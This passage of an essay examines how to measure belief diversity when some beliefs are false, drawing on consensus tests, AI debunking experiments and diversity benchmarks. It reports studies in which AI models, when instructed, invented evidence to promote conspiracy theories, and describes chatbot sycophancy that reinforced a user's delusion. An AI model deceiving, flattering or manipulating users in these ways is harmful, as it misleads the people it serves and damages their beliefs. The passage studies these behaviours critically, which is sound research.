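That edit was part of a political bargain. Senator Bill Cassidy, the committee chair, had been withholding support from Erica Schwartz, President Trump's nominee to lead the CDC. The health department replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. *Vote on CDC nominee clinched with change to CDC's website* (Owermohle, 2026) reports that Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and agreed to support her. Three days later, he conceded in an interview that the page was not a good-faith attempt to stop misinformation (Mother Jones, *It Looks Like Sen. Bill Cassidy Is Hurting Public Health Again*, 2026). When his committee voted for Schwartz the following week, he said that any claim of a link was wrong and that the administration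 would keep working to remove misinformation (Owermohle, *White House nominee for CDC director advances to full Senate vote*, 2026). In early September, the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page still contained the main claims from the previous November.

In August Trump ordered changes to childhood vaccination and blamed the existing schedule for a rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's own research had still not produced evidence of a link.

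Most Americans do not seem to have followed the CDC. IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) describes a survey that month in which 55% of adults felt closer to the paediatricians' statement that studies have found no credible link, and 18% to the CDC's new wording. About 68% rejected the claim that vaccines such as MMR cause autism, statistically the same as in 2022.

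In October 2025, a validity filter built from the CDC's website would have removed "vaccines cause autism" from a diversity score. Using the same website a month later, the filter might have admitted that claim and removed "vaccines do not cause autism", although researchers had learned nothing in between to justify the change.

### Asking the scientists

A developer could rely on scientists in general instead of one agency. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) advises us to look at how scientists regard a claim instead of trying to assess the evidence ourselves. He counts a claim as future-proof if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He believes scientists have never overturned a claim that met these conditions.

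That record is hard to check, because nobody surveyed the geologists of 1920. Historians have to reconstruct what those geologists would have said, and they might be tempted to exclude a community that made a mistake by deciding afterwards that it wasn't diverse enough. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt. Suppose historians found 300 independent claims that met the conditions, and all of them had survived. If each claim had a 1% chance of failing, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

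Vickers has also tested a quick way to survey scientists. His team asked researchers at 30 institutions in 12 countries whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. The question was deliberately easy and took about ten seconds to answer. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* (2024) reports that 6,807 people replied, or 33.9% of those asked. Coda Story reports that an earlier pilot question about the colour of grass went badly because colleagues started arguing about whether colours exist outside our perception.

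A response rate of 33.9% is high for a survey of this size, but two-thirds of the scientists didn't answer. If 99% of those who replied to such a survey agreed with a claim, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 34% to almost 100%. It would probably be near 99% for an easy question, but the people who didn't reply might have different views on a politically dangerous one.

The 95% rule handles the COVID-19 and autism cases better than the official labels did. A minister rewriting a website would not change the results of a worldwide survey of scientists. In a survey on COVID-19 published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, 168 experts gave a natural origin an average probability of 77%. About one in five thought some other origin was at least as likely, so the claims that the virus came from animals and that it came from a laboratory would probably both fail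 Vickers's test.

The rule is less useful for the airliner. Perhaps 20 people have examined the wreckage, and no large international community studies what one air force did on one night. Many conspiracy theories concern particular events like this, and for those we still have to rely on documents, witnesses and the independence of the investigators.

### Why do the experts agree?

The philosopher Boaz Miller points out that scientists can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a shared bias or a common enemy. He argues that we can infer knowledge from agreement only when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement, and he thinks this is likely when three conditions hold. The researchers must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Their conclusion must appear to have support from several kinds of evidence. They must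 also come from varied social backgrounds, which makes a shared prejudice or interest a less likely explanation.

The early agreement about the origin of COVID-19 would have done poorly on this test. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised it, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but the signatories declared no competing interests. They also had very little evidence to compare. A reader who knew this could have explained their agreement without assuming the signatories knew where the virus came from.

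The agreement on vaccines and autism does much better on Miller's test. According to a statement quoted by Pharmacy Times, independent researchers in seven countries have conducted more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million participants. It would be hard to find one employer or political interest that could account for all of them. But an outsider has to know a good deal about a field to apply the test, and someone who thinks drug companies control all medical research will say that those companies are the common interest.

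*Consensus versus Unanimity* (Dellsén 2021) argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. An example with invented figures shows how this could happen. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true, and 100 experts give their opinions. There is a 90% chance that they think independently, in which case each endorses the theory with a probability of 97% if it is true and 10% if it is false. There is a 10% chance that they are under pressure to conform, in which case all 100 endorse it whether it is true or not. If all 100 endorse the theory, the probability that it is true rises only to about 59%, but if 97 endorse it and three dissent, it is almost certainly true.

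If all 100 agree, the probability that the theory is true rises only from 50% to 59%, because pressure is a likely explanation of their agreement. If 97 agree, it rises to almost 100%, because the three dissenters would not have spoken up under such pressure. These results assume a 10% chance of pressure. If that chance were 0.1%, unanimity would raise the probability to 98%.

This supports Mill's point that outsiders have more reason to trust experts' agreement when objectors are free to speak. But dissenters provide this reassurance only if they hold their view for their own reasons. If a ministry paid three of 100 scientists to keep doubting that vaccines are safe, we could no longer infer from their doubts whether the other 97 were free to disagree. So Dellsén's argument supports leaving dissenters alone but counts against deliberately maintaining a supply of them.

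Vickers's threshold may also have a drawback. *Should We Aim for Consensus?* warns that demanding near-unanimity damages scientists' discussions and their openness with the public. If the authorities treated a claim as settled at 95% agreement and unsettled at 94%, scientists who cared about the outcome would have a reason to keep quiet about their doubts, and the survey would become less informative.

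### When one label in 100 is wrong

Each of these tests will sometimes fail. Suppose careful reviewers label 1,000 claims as false and are right about 99% of them, so that about ten of the claims are true. Should we preserve the other 990 for the sake of those ten?

Let B be the average loss to society if a true claim dies out, and H the average harm if a false one survives. If we can only keep all 1,000 or let all of them disappear, keeping them is better when

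10 × B > 990 × H

which means that B must be more than 99 times H. If the claims are about the shape of the Earth, H is close to zero and keeping them costs little. If they discourage parents from vaccinating their children, H is much larger, but so is B if one of the ten is a true warning about a dangerous drug.

The answer also depends on how easily people can reverse a label. If they usually correct a mistake after only a tenth of the loss has occurred, keeping everything is worthwhile only if B is more than 990 times H. Facebook reversed its ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made in less than four months, but the men in the Tuskegee study waited 40 years for a correction.

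Mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, either. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims accuse the reviewers or their employers of wrongdoing, and eight of the ten true claims are among them. Keeping these 100 claims alive is worthwhile if B is more than 11.5 times H. For the other 900, B would have to be more than 449 times H. A government could therefore let its health agency label claims about the shape of the Earth, but leave accusations against the agency to courts and reporters.

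The 99% precision also needs to be checked. If 95% of the claims that reach the reviewers are false, they could achieve a precision of 95% by labelling everything false without reading it. To be reasonably confident that the error rate was below 1%, outsiders would have to recheck a random sample of about 300 labels and find no mistakes. Even that would prove little if they shared the reviewers' biases.

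Correcting a label requires someone who still doubts it, but not necessarily many believers. Retraction Watch reports that the investigation of the hepatitis B study began after Adam Capps, a cyber security expert, posted his concerns online in June 2024 and sent them to the journal. The journal took almost two years to retract the study. Capps needed access to the paper and editors obliged to answer him, and faster answers would have helped more than additional doubters.

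## When AI systems change conspiracy beliefs, do people move toward the truth?

Correctly labelling a theory as false doesn't change believers' minds. Many psychologists doubted that evidence could, because a conspiracy theory may give its believers a sense of control or tie them to a group. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of earlier attempts, combined 56 samples with 27,996 people. It found modest reductions in belief, particularly from fact-checking and from offering another explanation, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Since 2024, researchers have also tested conversations with AI systems.

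### Eight minutes with a chatbot

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs had been too general. Two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence, and a standard leaflet may address neither person's reasons. So the researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and say what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarised each theory in a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then discussed their theory with the model, which the researchers had told to argue them out of it, in a three-round conversation that averaged about eight minutes. The others talked to the model about an unrelated topic.

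In the first experiment, as reported in 2024, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than among those who had not. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Both were falls of about 20% from people's initial level of belief. Participants in the first experiment showed no significant rebound after ten days or two months. The dialogues worked less well on people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, but even their belief fell by about six points.

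Most believers still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Someone who drops below the midpoint may not have accepted the truth. Suppose 100 of the 400 people who doubt the official account of the airliner crash give up their theories, 25 from each. If they all accept the investigators' account, Hill–Shannon diversity falls from 3.41 to 2.79. If they become undecided instead, and we count "don't know" as a separate position, diversity rises to 3.72. Goldman would call both changes improvements, since he ranks suspended judgement above false belief.

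A chatbot that made people less suspicious in general would also lead them to stop believing in conspiracies that really happened. The published article reported that the dialogues did not reduce belief in true conspiracies, and that a professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims found 127 true and one misleading. Both results are reassuring, but failing to find a drop in true beliefs is weaker evidence than showing directly that people can tell true conspiracies from false ones.

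### A correction, and what other studies add

In June 2026, *Science* warned readers about problems in the data from the study, which it had published. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not applied the screening criteria as described in their article. A mistake in merging code had also added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the conclusions would change.

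The researchers added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, on 29 September 2026. The primary analyses now include 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after the conversation, down from 2,190 in the original article. Belief still fell by about 20% on average, and the drop still lasted two months. The more precise figures above for each experiment come from the 2024 version, so the corrected figures may differ slightly.

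Because the researchers who ran the study also made this correction, tests by other people count for more. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from the Netherlands and Germany, where chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health.

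Neither of two studies suggests that the label "AI" makes a chatbot more persuasive, as it might if people thought machines were impartial. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI tool and others that they were talking to a human expert, though all were talking to a language model. Belief fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Ballot and colleagues conclude that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracy theories despite people knowing that they are AI.

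The evidence in the conversation seems to matter more. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. They identified relevant facts and evidence as the main reason for the effect. We would hope to see this if people are moving towards the truth for good reasons, but it doesn't yet show that they would resist made-up evidence.

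### Persuading people before the facts are in

A model can draw on decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the moon landings. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a model could also reduce such beliefs in the first days after an event, when little evidence exists. They ran one experiment after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and another after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 1,514 people who held conspiratorial views about the events.

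Half the participants talked to one of Google's Gemini models, which the researchers had instructed to argue against the participants' theories. A quarter read 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. On a 100-point scale, the debunking dialogue lowered people's belief in their theories by 7.0 points more than the pet debate in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. The fact sheet lowered belief by only about one point.

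These effects are roughly half the size of those in the 2024 study, and the model's approach differed when less was known about the event. After the assassination attempt on Trump, when nobody knew the gunman's motive, the model relied less on facts and reasoning than it had in earlier conversations about familiar theories. It relied more on advice to wait, questions about what would support people's suspicions, and recommendations of credible sources. After the Kirk killing, when more was known, its approach was closer to the one it used for old theories.

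The experiments give mixed evidence on whether people moved toward the truth or only became less suspicious. In the Trump experiment, their trust in the official explanation didn't rise significantly, perhaps because there was hardly an official explanation to trust. In the Kirk experiment, it rose by 5.1 points compared with the pet debate. However, in 34 of the Kirk conversations the model wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Leaving those conversations out made no substantive difference to the immediate results.

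The researchers had also chosen the model's side in advance, so it could argue against a theory whether or not the theory was false. In the three days after Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, a chatbot with the same instructions would have argued against the correct explanation. It could have said, truthfully, that officials blamed a technical fault and that nobody had proved otherwise. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that some unfolding conspiracies will be real. They hope that debunking would fail then, at least where evidence of the plot is available, but such evidence is often unavailable in the first few days.

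Still, caution can be good advice even when a plot later turns out to be real. People in the two experiments began with an average score of about 64 out of 100 on the measures of conspiratorial belief, which is a lot of confidence to have in a secret plot within days of an event. A chatbot that said "we don't know yet" would move them towards what the evidence supported at the time. It would have to say the same to people who were certain there was no plot. On the third view of diversity, which protects dissent while a question is open, it would be better to instruct a chatbot to do this than to argue against every conspiracy theory.

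It's unclear whether the effect of debunking carries over to the next event. Two months after the rally, police found another gunman on Trump's property. Among the 270 believers who returned for a survey about it, those who had had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that most people would never learn the truth. But after a deadly attack on a church in Michigan, the debunking group did not differ significantly from the control group among the 872 believers who returned from the Kirk experiment. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned.

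### The same skill in the other direction

None of these experiments can show whether evidence persuades people because it is true or because it sounds like evidence. Answering that requires testing how well an AI system persuades people when it argues for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a dialogue in which an AI system argued either for the theory (promoting) or against it (debunking).

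In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards and gave it permission to invent evidence. Promoting a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points and debunking one lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The standard version of GPT-4o gave much the same result. In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew that permission and told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they tested four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. The table shows three of them alongside the GPT-4o results.

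| AI system | Change in belief after promoting | Change after debunking | Share of promoting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

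By contrast, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. People assigned to conversations where it was told to promote their theory ended up believing it 14 points less. Newer models may behave better or worse than any of these, but GPT-5.2 shows that developers can build a capable system that mostly refuses to promote conspiracy theories.

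People did not think worse of the systems that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting system's arguments as stronger than the debunking system's, and said the promoting system told them more that they hadn't heard before. They also found it less adversarial, unsurprisingly, since it was agreeing with something they half believed. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of dialogue, and slightly more after promotion.

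There are some signs that the truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% in the promoting group. Corrections also worked. After the promoting dialogues, the researchers told participants that the AI might have lied to them, and another AI system rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the dialogues. Outside an experiment, though, nobody is likely to tell a user straight away that a chatbot has deceived her. And since the researchers rightly corrected everyone within minutes, they couldn't learn how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

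The instruction to argue truthfully cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds in two ways. In 15% of the promoting conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect that the standard model had without the instruction. The researchers didn't preregister this experiment separately, and they label its results exploratory, but it used the same design as the second experiment, and the difference was large.

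The remaining 4.6 points matter because a system can mislead people with true statements. A chatbot promoting the missile theory could accurately say that the air force held an exercise that week and took a month to release its radar records, but never mention the broken bolt. Across the first three experiments, promotion raised belief by 5 to 12 points even in the conversations with the most accurate claims. A validity filter that checked claims one at a time would let most of those conversations through.

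### What people would say in public

The fourth experiment also asked participants, before and after the conversation, to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the proportion who would post in favour rose by less than nine points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Gemini's promotion made no clear difference, and the proportion fell by 20.8 points after GPT-5.2's attempts to promote the theory.

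Nobody published anything, so these are only stated intentions. If they're a fair guide, false theories face a barrier in public that they don't face in private, perhaps because people worry about their reputations. That is good for people who read the posts, but it makes the diversity of beliefs harder to measure. Debunking made people less willing to spread their theory even when it hadn't changed their minds, so a researcher who measured beliefs from social media would count some people as corrected who had only gone quiet. Mill would have been uneasy about their silence, because doubters who say nothing can't show others where an argument is weak.

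### When agreement is evidence

These experiments suggest that an AI system could lead 900 people to believe either the truth about the crash or the missile theory, and that its operator's instructions may determine which. The diversity score would be the same in both cases. So when people agree after talking to such a system, their agreement may reflect only what its operator wanted.

A small calculation makes this clearer. Suppose we know only that a chatbot has brought a population to agree on an account of the crash, and we think its operator was equally likely to promote the true account or a false one. If the system would have succeeded 80% of the time in either case, the agreement tells us nothing, and the chance that the account is true stays at 50%. If it would have succeeded 80% of the time with the truth but 30% of the time with a falsehood, the chance rises to 73%. To get to 98%,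 falsehoods would have to succeed only 2% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

So when an AI system persuades people of a claim, their agreement is evidence that the claim is true only to the extent that the system is less persuasive when it argues for falsehoods. Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful widened this gap, and whatever OpenAI did to GPT-5.2 widened it more. But users can't see the instructions or check 35 claims during a five-minute conversation, and people in the experiments didn't sense that they were being misled. Outsiders would need to test the system by asking it to promote falsehoods. Even a system that passed would depend on its sources, and could repeat a health agency's mistake while trying to be accurate.

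### Falsehoods made to measure

In these experiments the operator chose which side the system argued, but a chatbot can also agree with whatever the user already believes. After a plane crash, such a chatbot will confirm one man's belief that a missile hit the plane, another's that the airline caused the crash for the insurance money, and a third's that the crash was a coded message meant for him, rather than push them all towards one account.

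A flattering chatbot that leads people to develop their own theories would raise diversity, sometimes substantially. In the original group of 1,000, 600 people accept the accurate account. If the chatbot led 100 of them to each develop a different theory, Hill–Shannon diversity would more than double, from 3.41 to 7.09, because each new theory would have only one believer.

The promoting experiments show that something like this is possible. Participants brought their own theories, about 47% of which fitted none of the 18 topics Costello and colleagues used to sort them. A system that agreed with each person strengthened many unrelated beliefs at once. But the researchers had told it to do this, so we also need to know whether chatbots do it unprompted.

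Sometimes they do, but AI systems can also reinforce false beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable, and later said the update had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. That August, Hill and Freedman described an extreme case in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (The New York Times). Over three weeks and some 300 hours, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and it reassured him. He began to let go of the belief after he described the idea to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly untrue.

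We can't infer from one case how common this is, and some people who develop delusions while using a chatbot might have developed them anyway. There is broader evidence of flattery itself. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. But that study concerned how users had behaved towards others, and a model that excuses a user's rudeness may still correct him about vaccines. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand says that commercial chatbots mostly give good information but also aim to please, and that it's unclear how far they will correct a user rather than praise him.

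However common it is, this kind of diversity has little value. Mill's dissenters help other people by arguing with them, and the stubborn scientists in Zollman's model share their results. Someone whose theory stays in a private conversation with a chatbot does neither. He doesn't benefit from an opponent either, because the chatbot has taken the place of the friend who might have told him he was wrong.

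### Does debunking respect the believer?

Someone can correct a person's false belief and still wrong her, for example by deceiving her. *On Liberty* allows us to reason with a man, persuade him or plead with him for his own good, but not to force him. By that standard the debunking dialogues were acceptable. Participants had consented, those in the 2024 study knew they were talking to an AI, and anyone could leave. In the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, compared with three who dropped out of the conversation about pets.

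How the AI persuades people also matters, because a person's autonomy is safer when she changes her mind for reasons she has considered than when she gives in to flattery or fatigue. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* quotes a preprint which found that people who felt persuaded "overwhelmingly cited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach". This is encouraging, but people don't always know what changed their minds.

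The experiments in which the chatbot promoted conspiracy beliefs give us reason to be less comfortable. The standard GPT-4o wrote about 1,250 words per conversation, roughly ten times as many as the participant. If made-up facts move people as far as real ones, people are responding to what looks like evidence, and they have little chance to examine it. Someone persuaded this way by a truthful chatbot now holds a better belief, but partly by luck, since a dishonest chatbot could have persuaded her just as easily.

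Much the same is true of a patient who believes her doctor, and we don't usually think the doctor has violated her autonomy by being right. But we can ask whether she would keep her new belief if she found out how the doctor had persuaded her. In the fourth experiment, a second AI system reviewed both the debunking and the promoting conversations and rebutted the false claims in them. This eliminated the effect of promotion but not that of debunking. That is some evidence that debunking gave people reasons that hold up under review, although the reviewing system was also a language model and may have missed the same errors.

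A gentler method is to ask questions. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theories, and they became less convinced of those theories. This leaves more of the thinking to the believer, but it isn't neutral, because somebody still decides which beliefs to ask about. A chatbot that questioned only people who doubted the official account would be steering them too.

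Consent will be harder to get outside the laboratory. Costello and colleagues admit that getting believers to talk to a debunking chatbot is a substantial challenge. According to The Wall Street Journal's interview, debunking bots are coming soon to X and Facebook, where they can reply to a post and reach everyone who reads the comments. A user who posts a theory in public has invited replies, so a labelled bot that answers once seems no worse than a stranger who does the same. A bot that pretended to be a person would be worse, and the experiment with the supposed human expert suggests that it would gain little by pretending.

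The instruction to persuade is a more awkward problem. A good investigator arguing with a missile theorist would change her mind if he produced a genuine radar record, but a model instructed to persuade him will try to explain it away. Developers could instead tell the model to acknowledge when the user has a point and to give up its position if the evidence goes against it. It might persuade fewer people, but it would treat the believer as someone who could be right, and it would be less likely to talk him out of a true theory.

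## How a diversity metric could treat false beliefs

A developer could test whether a chatbot narrows its users' beliefs by surveying them before and after they talk to it and comparing the diversity of their beliefs. But a fall in plain Hill–Shannon diversity wouldn't show whether the chatbot had corrected people or misled them. The developer could include truth in the score in several ways, but some produce odd results that are hard to see without working through the numbers.

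The examples below use invented figures for the same 1,000 people and their five beliefs about the airliner. In the mixed state, 600 people believe the accurate account and 100 believe each of the four false theories. In the corrected state, 900 believe the accurate account and 25 believe each false theory. In the takeover, 900 believe the missile theory and 25 hold each of the other four beliefs.

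### Five ways to score the crash

The simplest method is to count every belief, as Wright, Masud and colleagues did with language models' claims in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). This gives 3.41 in the mixed state and 1.59 in each of the other two.

A validity filter leaves only the accurate account, so its share is 1 and the score is exp(−1 × ln 1) = 1 in all three states.

A milder method is to discount false beliefs instead of removing them, for example by counting each person who holds one as 0.05 of a person. In the mixed state, the accurate account then has a weight of 600 and each of the four false theories has a weight of 5. The accurate account's share is 96.8%, each false theory's share is 0.8%, and the diversity is 1.21. In the corrected state, the diversity is 1.04. In the takeover, the missile theory has a weight of 45, the accurate account 25 and the other three theories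 1.25 each. The missile theory's share is 61%, the accurate account's is 34%, each of the other three has 1.7%, and the diversity is 2.40.

The discount therefore gives the most wrong of these populations the highest score. It counts the 900 missile theorists as a group not much bigger than the 25 people who know the truth, so the population seems fairly evenly divided. The score would reach its maximum of 5 if about 12 people held the accurate account and about 247 held each false theory. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.05, the takeover (1.70) would score below the mixed state (2.48), so the ranking depends on a number that the designer has to make up.

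Another method is to multiply diversity by average quality, as Nguyen and Dieng (2024) proposed in *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores and Their Application to Diverse Experimental Design*. They measure diversity with the Vendi score, which resembles Hill–Shannon diversity but can also account for how similar items are. To compute it, a researcher fills a table with the similarity of every pair of items, finds the table's eigenvalues, scales them to add up to 1, and takes the exponential of their Shannon entropy. If any two people's beliefs are either identical or completely different, the scaled eigenvalues are the shares of people who hold each belief, so the score equals Hill–Shannon diversity. If every pair of the four false theories had a similarity of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the score for the mixed state would fall from 3.41 to 3.01.

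The quality-weighted version is

quality-weighted score = average quality × Vendi score

If the accurate account has a quality of 1, each false theory has a quality of 0.05, and all five beliefs are treated as completely different, the average quality in the mixed state is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. Multiplying this by the diversity of 3.41 gives a score of 2.12. The corrected state scores 0.905 × 1.59 = 1.44, and the takeover scores 0.074 × 1.59 = 0.12. This method penalises the takeover, but it still counts the correction as a loss.

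Finally, a researcher could report accuracy and diversity separately. The mixed state has an accuracy of 60% and a diversity of 3.41, the corrected state 90% and 1.59, and the takeover 2.5% and 1.59. Only this method shows both that the correction was an improvement and that the takeover did severe harm.

| Method | Mixed | Corrected | Takeover | Corrected, but the missile theory proves true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
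| Count every belief | 3.41 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Remove false beliefs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount false beliefs to 0.05 | 1.21 | 1.04 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Multiply diversity by average quality | 2.12 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Report accuracy and diversity separately | 60% and 3.41 | 90% and 1.59 | 2.5% and 1.59 | 2.5% and 1.59 |

### Why multiplying by quality fails here

Nguyen and Dieng let the user of the quality-weighted score adjust how much rare items count, much as ecologists can with Hill numbers. But if the accurate account is already the most common belief, no setting makes the score rise when everyone comes to accept it. Let p be the share of people who hold the accurate account. On every setting, diversity is at least 1/p. Average quality is at least p, because the accurate account has a quality of 1 and false beliefs can't have a quality below zero. The score is the product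 of the two, so it is at least 1. When everyone accepts the accurate account, diversity and average quality are both 1, which gives the lowest score possible for a population in which the truth is the most common belief.

With the figures used here, the product peaks at about 2.13 when 560 people hold the accurate account and 110 hold each false theory. An official trying to maximise the product would want 440 people to keep believing a false theory.

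Nguyen and Dieng designed the score for searches with many good answers, such as a search for different molecules that might work as drugs. In those searches, their algorithms made 70% to 170% more "effective discoveries" than the comparison methods. The crash has only one correct explanation, so any additional explanation must be false. The score would be more useful for a question such as how to prevent the next crash, since airlines could inspect bolts more often, redesign them or fit sensors, and a good list would include all three.

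A designer also can't make the penalty harsher by giving false beliefs a negative quality. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025), which uses the same score to compare search algorithms, notes that the score is meaningful only if average quality isn't negative. If false beliefs had a quality of −1, the takeover would score −1.51. If the 975 people who were wrong then split evenly among the four false theories, diversity would rise and the score would drop to −4.13, even though the same number of people would be wrong.

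### If the missile theory turns out to be true

The last column of the table shows what happens if the labels were mistaken. The population is in the corrected state, and years later an officer releases a radar recording that proves a missile did hit the plane. Nobody has changed their mind yet, but reviewers now have to label the missile theory true and the mechanical account false, so 25 people are right and 975 are wrong. The scores that account for truth become the same as in the takeover.

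Every score that relied on the old labels was therefore misleading from the start. A researcher who reported 90% accuracy should have reported 2.5%. The diversity figure of 1.59 was still correct because it didn't depend on the labels.

The methods also differ in how much data they preserve for later corrections. A plain count requires a list of all five beliefs and how many people held each, so the list still shows 25 missile theorists. If a team applied a validity filter before saving its data, the archive would contain only the mechanical account, and nobody could go back to those 25 people and ask what they knew. The discounted and quality-weighted scores are single numbers, so researchers can recalculate them only if they have kept the original counts. If they report diversity and accuracy separately, they need to replace only the accuracy figure.

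With any of these methods, researchers can take an easy precaution by saving every belief and its count, and recording the labels in a separate column with the date and reasons for each. This keeps a record of the missile theory even if people stop believing it.

### Benchmarks that combine validity and diversity

AI researchers have tried several of these methods on the output of language models. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,100 prompts ten times each on 20 models and reported how many of the ten answers were meaningfully different, along with a score that combines novelty and quality. An answer adds its quality to the score if it is new and nothing if it repeats an earlier one. Each position counts for 80% as much as the one before, because some users will have stopped reading.

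Choosing a model by diversity alone can mean choosing a less useful one. Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers, an average of 6.74 out of ten, but its combined score was only 2.81. Google's Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.66 distinct answers and had the highest combined score, 4.63. However, the quality ratings came from a reward model, an AI system trained to score how good a response is, and such systems don't check facts as an investigator would. A fluent, confident case for the missile theory might well get a high rating.

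Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, used a stricter test. They asked models to write computer programs and called a program valid if it ran without errors and returned a result. They counted two programs as different if they gave different outputs. Models trained on human preferences often looked less diverse than the others on measures that ignored quality, but they produced more distinct valid programs because many more of their programs ran.

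One of their formulas can let errors back into the score. It gives a pair of programs no credit if both are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and full credit otherwise, even if only one of the two is valid. Applied to pairs of people in the crash example, the formula gives 0.48 in the mixed state, 0.18 in the corrected state and 0.05 in the takeover, so the correction again looks like a loss. The version that Shypula and colleagues used for stories avoids this by multiplying the quality of the two items, so a pair with one worthless item scores zero.

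Other benchmarks report validity and variety separately. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gave models observations that several hypotheses could explain, such as the results of switching off genes in yeast. It measured the share of proposals that fitted the observations, the share that didn't repeat earlier proposals, and the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found. In the yeast test, three models proposed nothing that fitted the data, yet 57% to 86% of their proposals didn't repeat earlier ones. In a harder test with 160 valid hypotheses, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the possibilities. A single score could have hidden the difference between a model that makes varied mistakes and one that keeps repeating correct answers.

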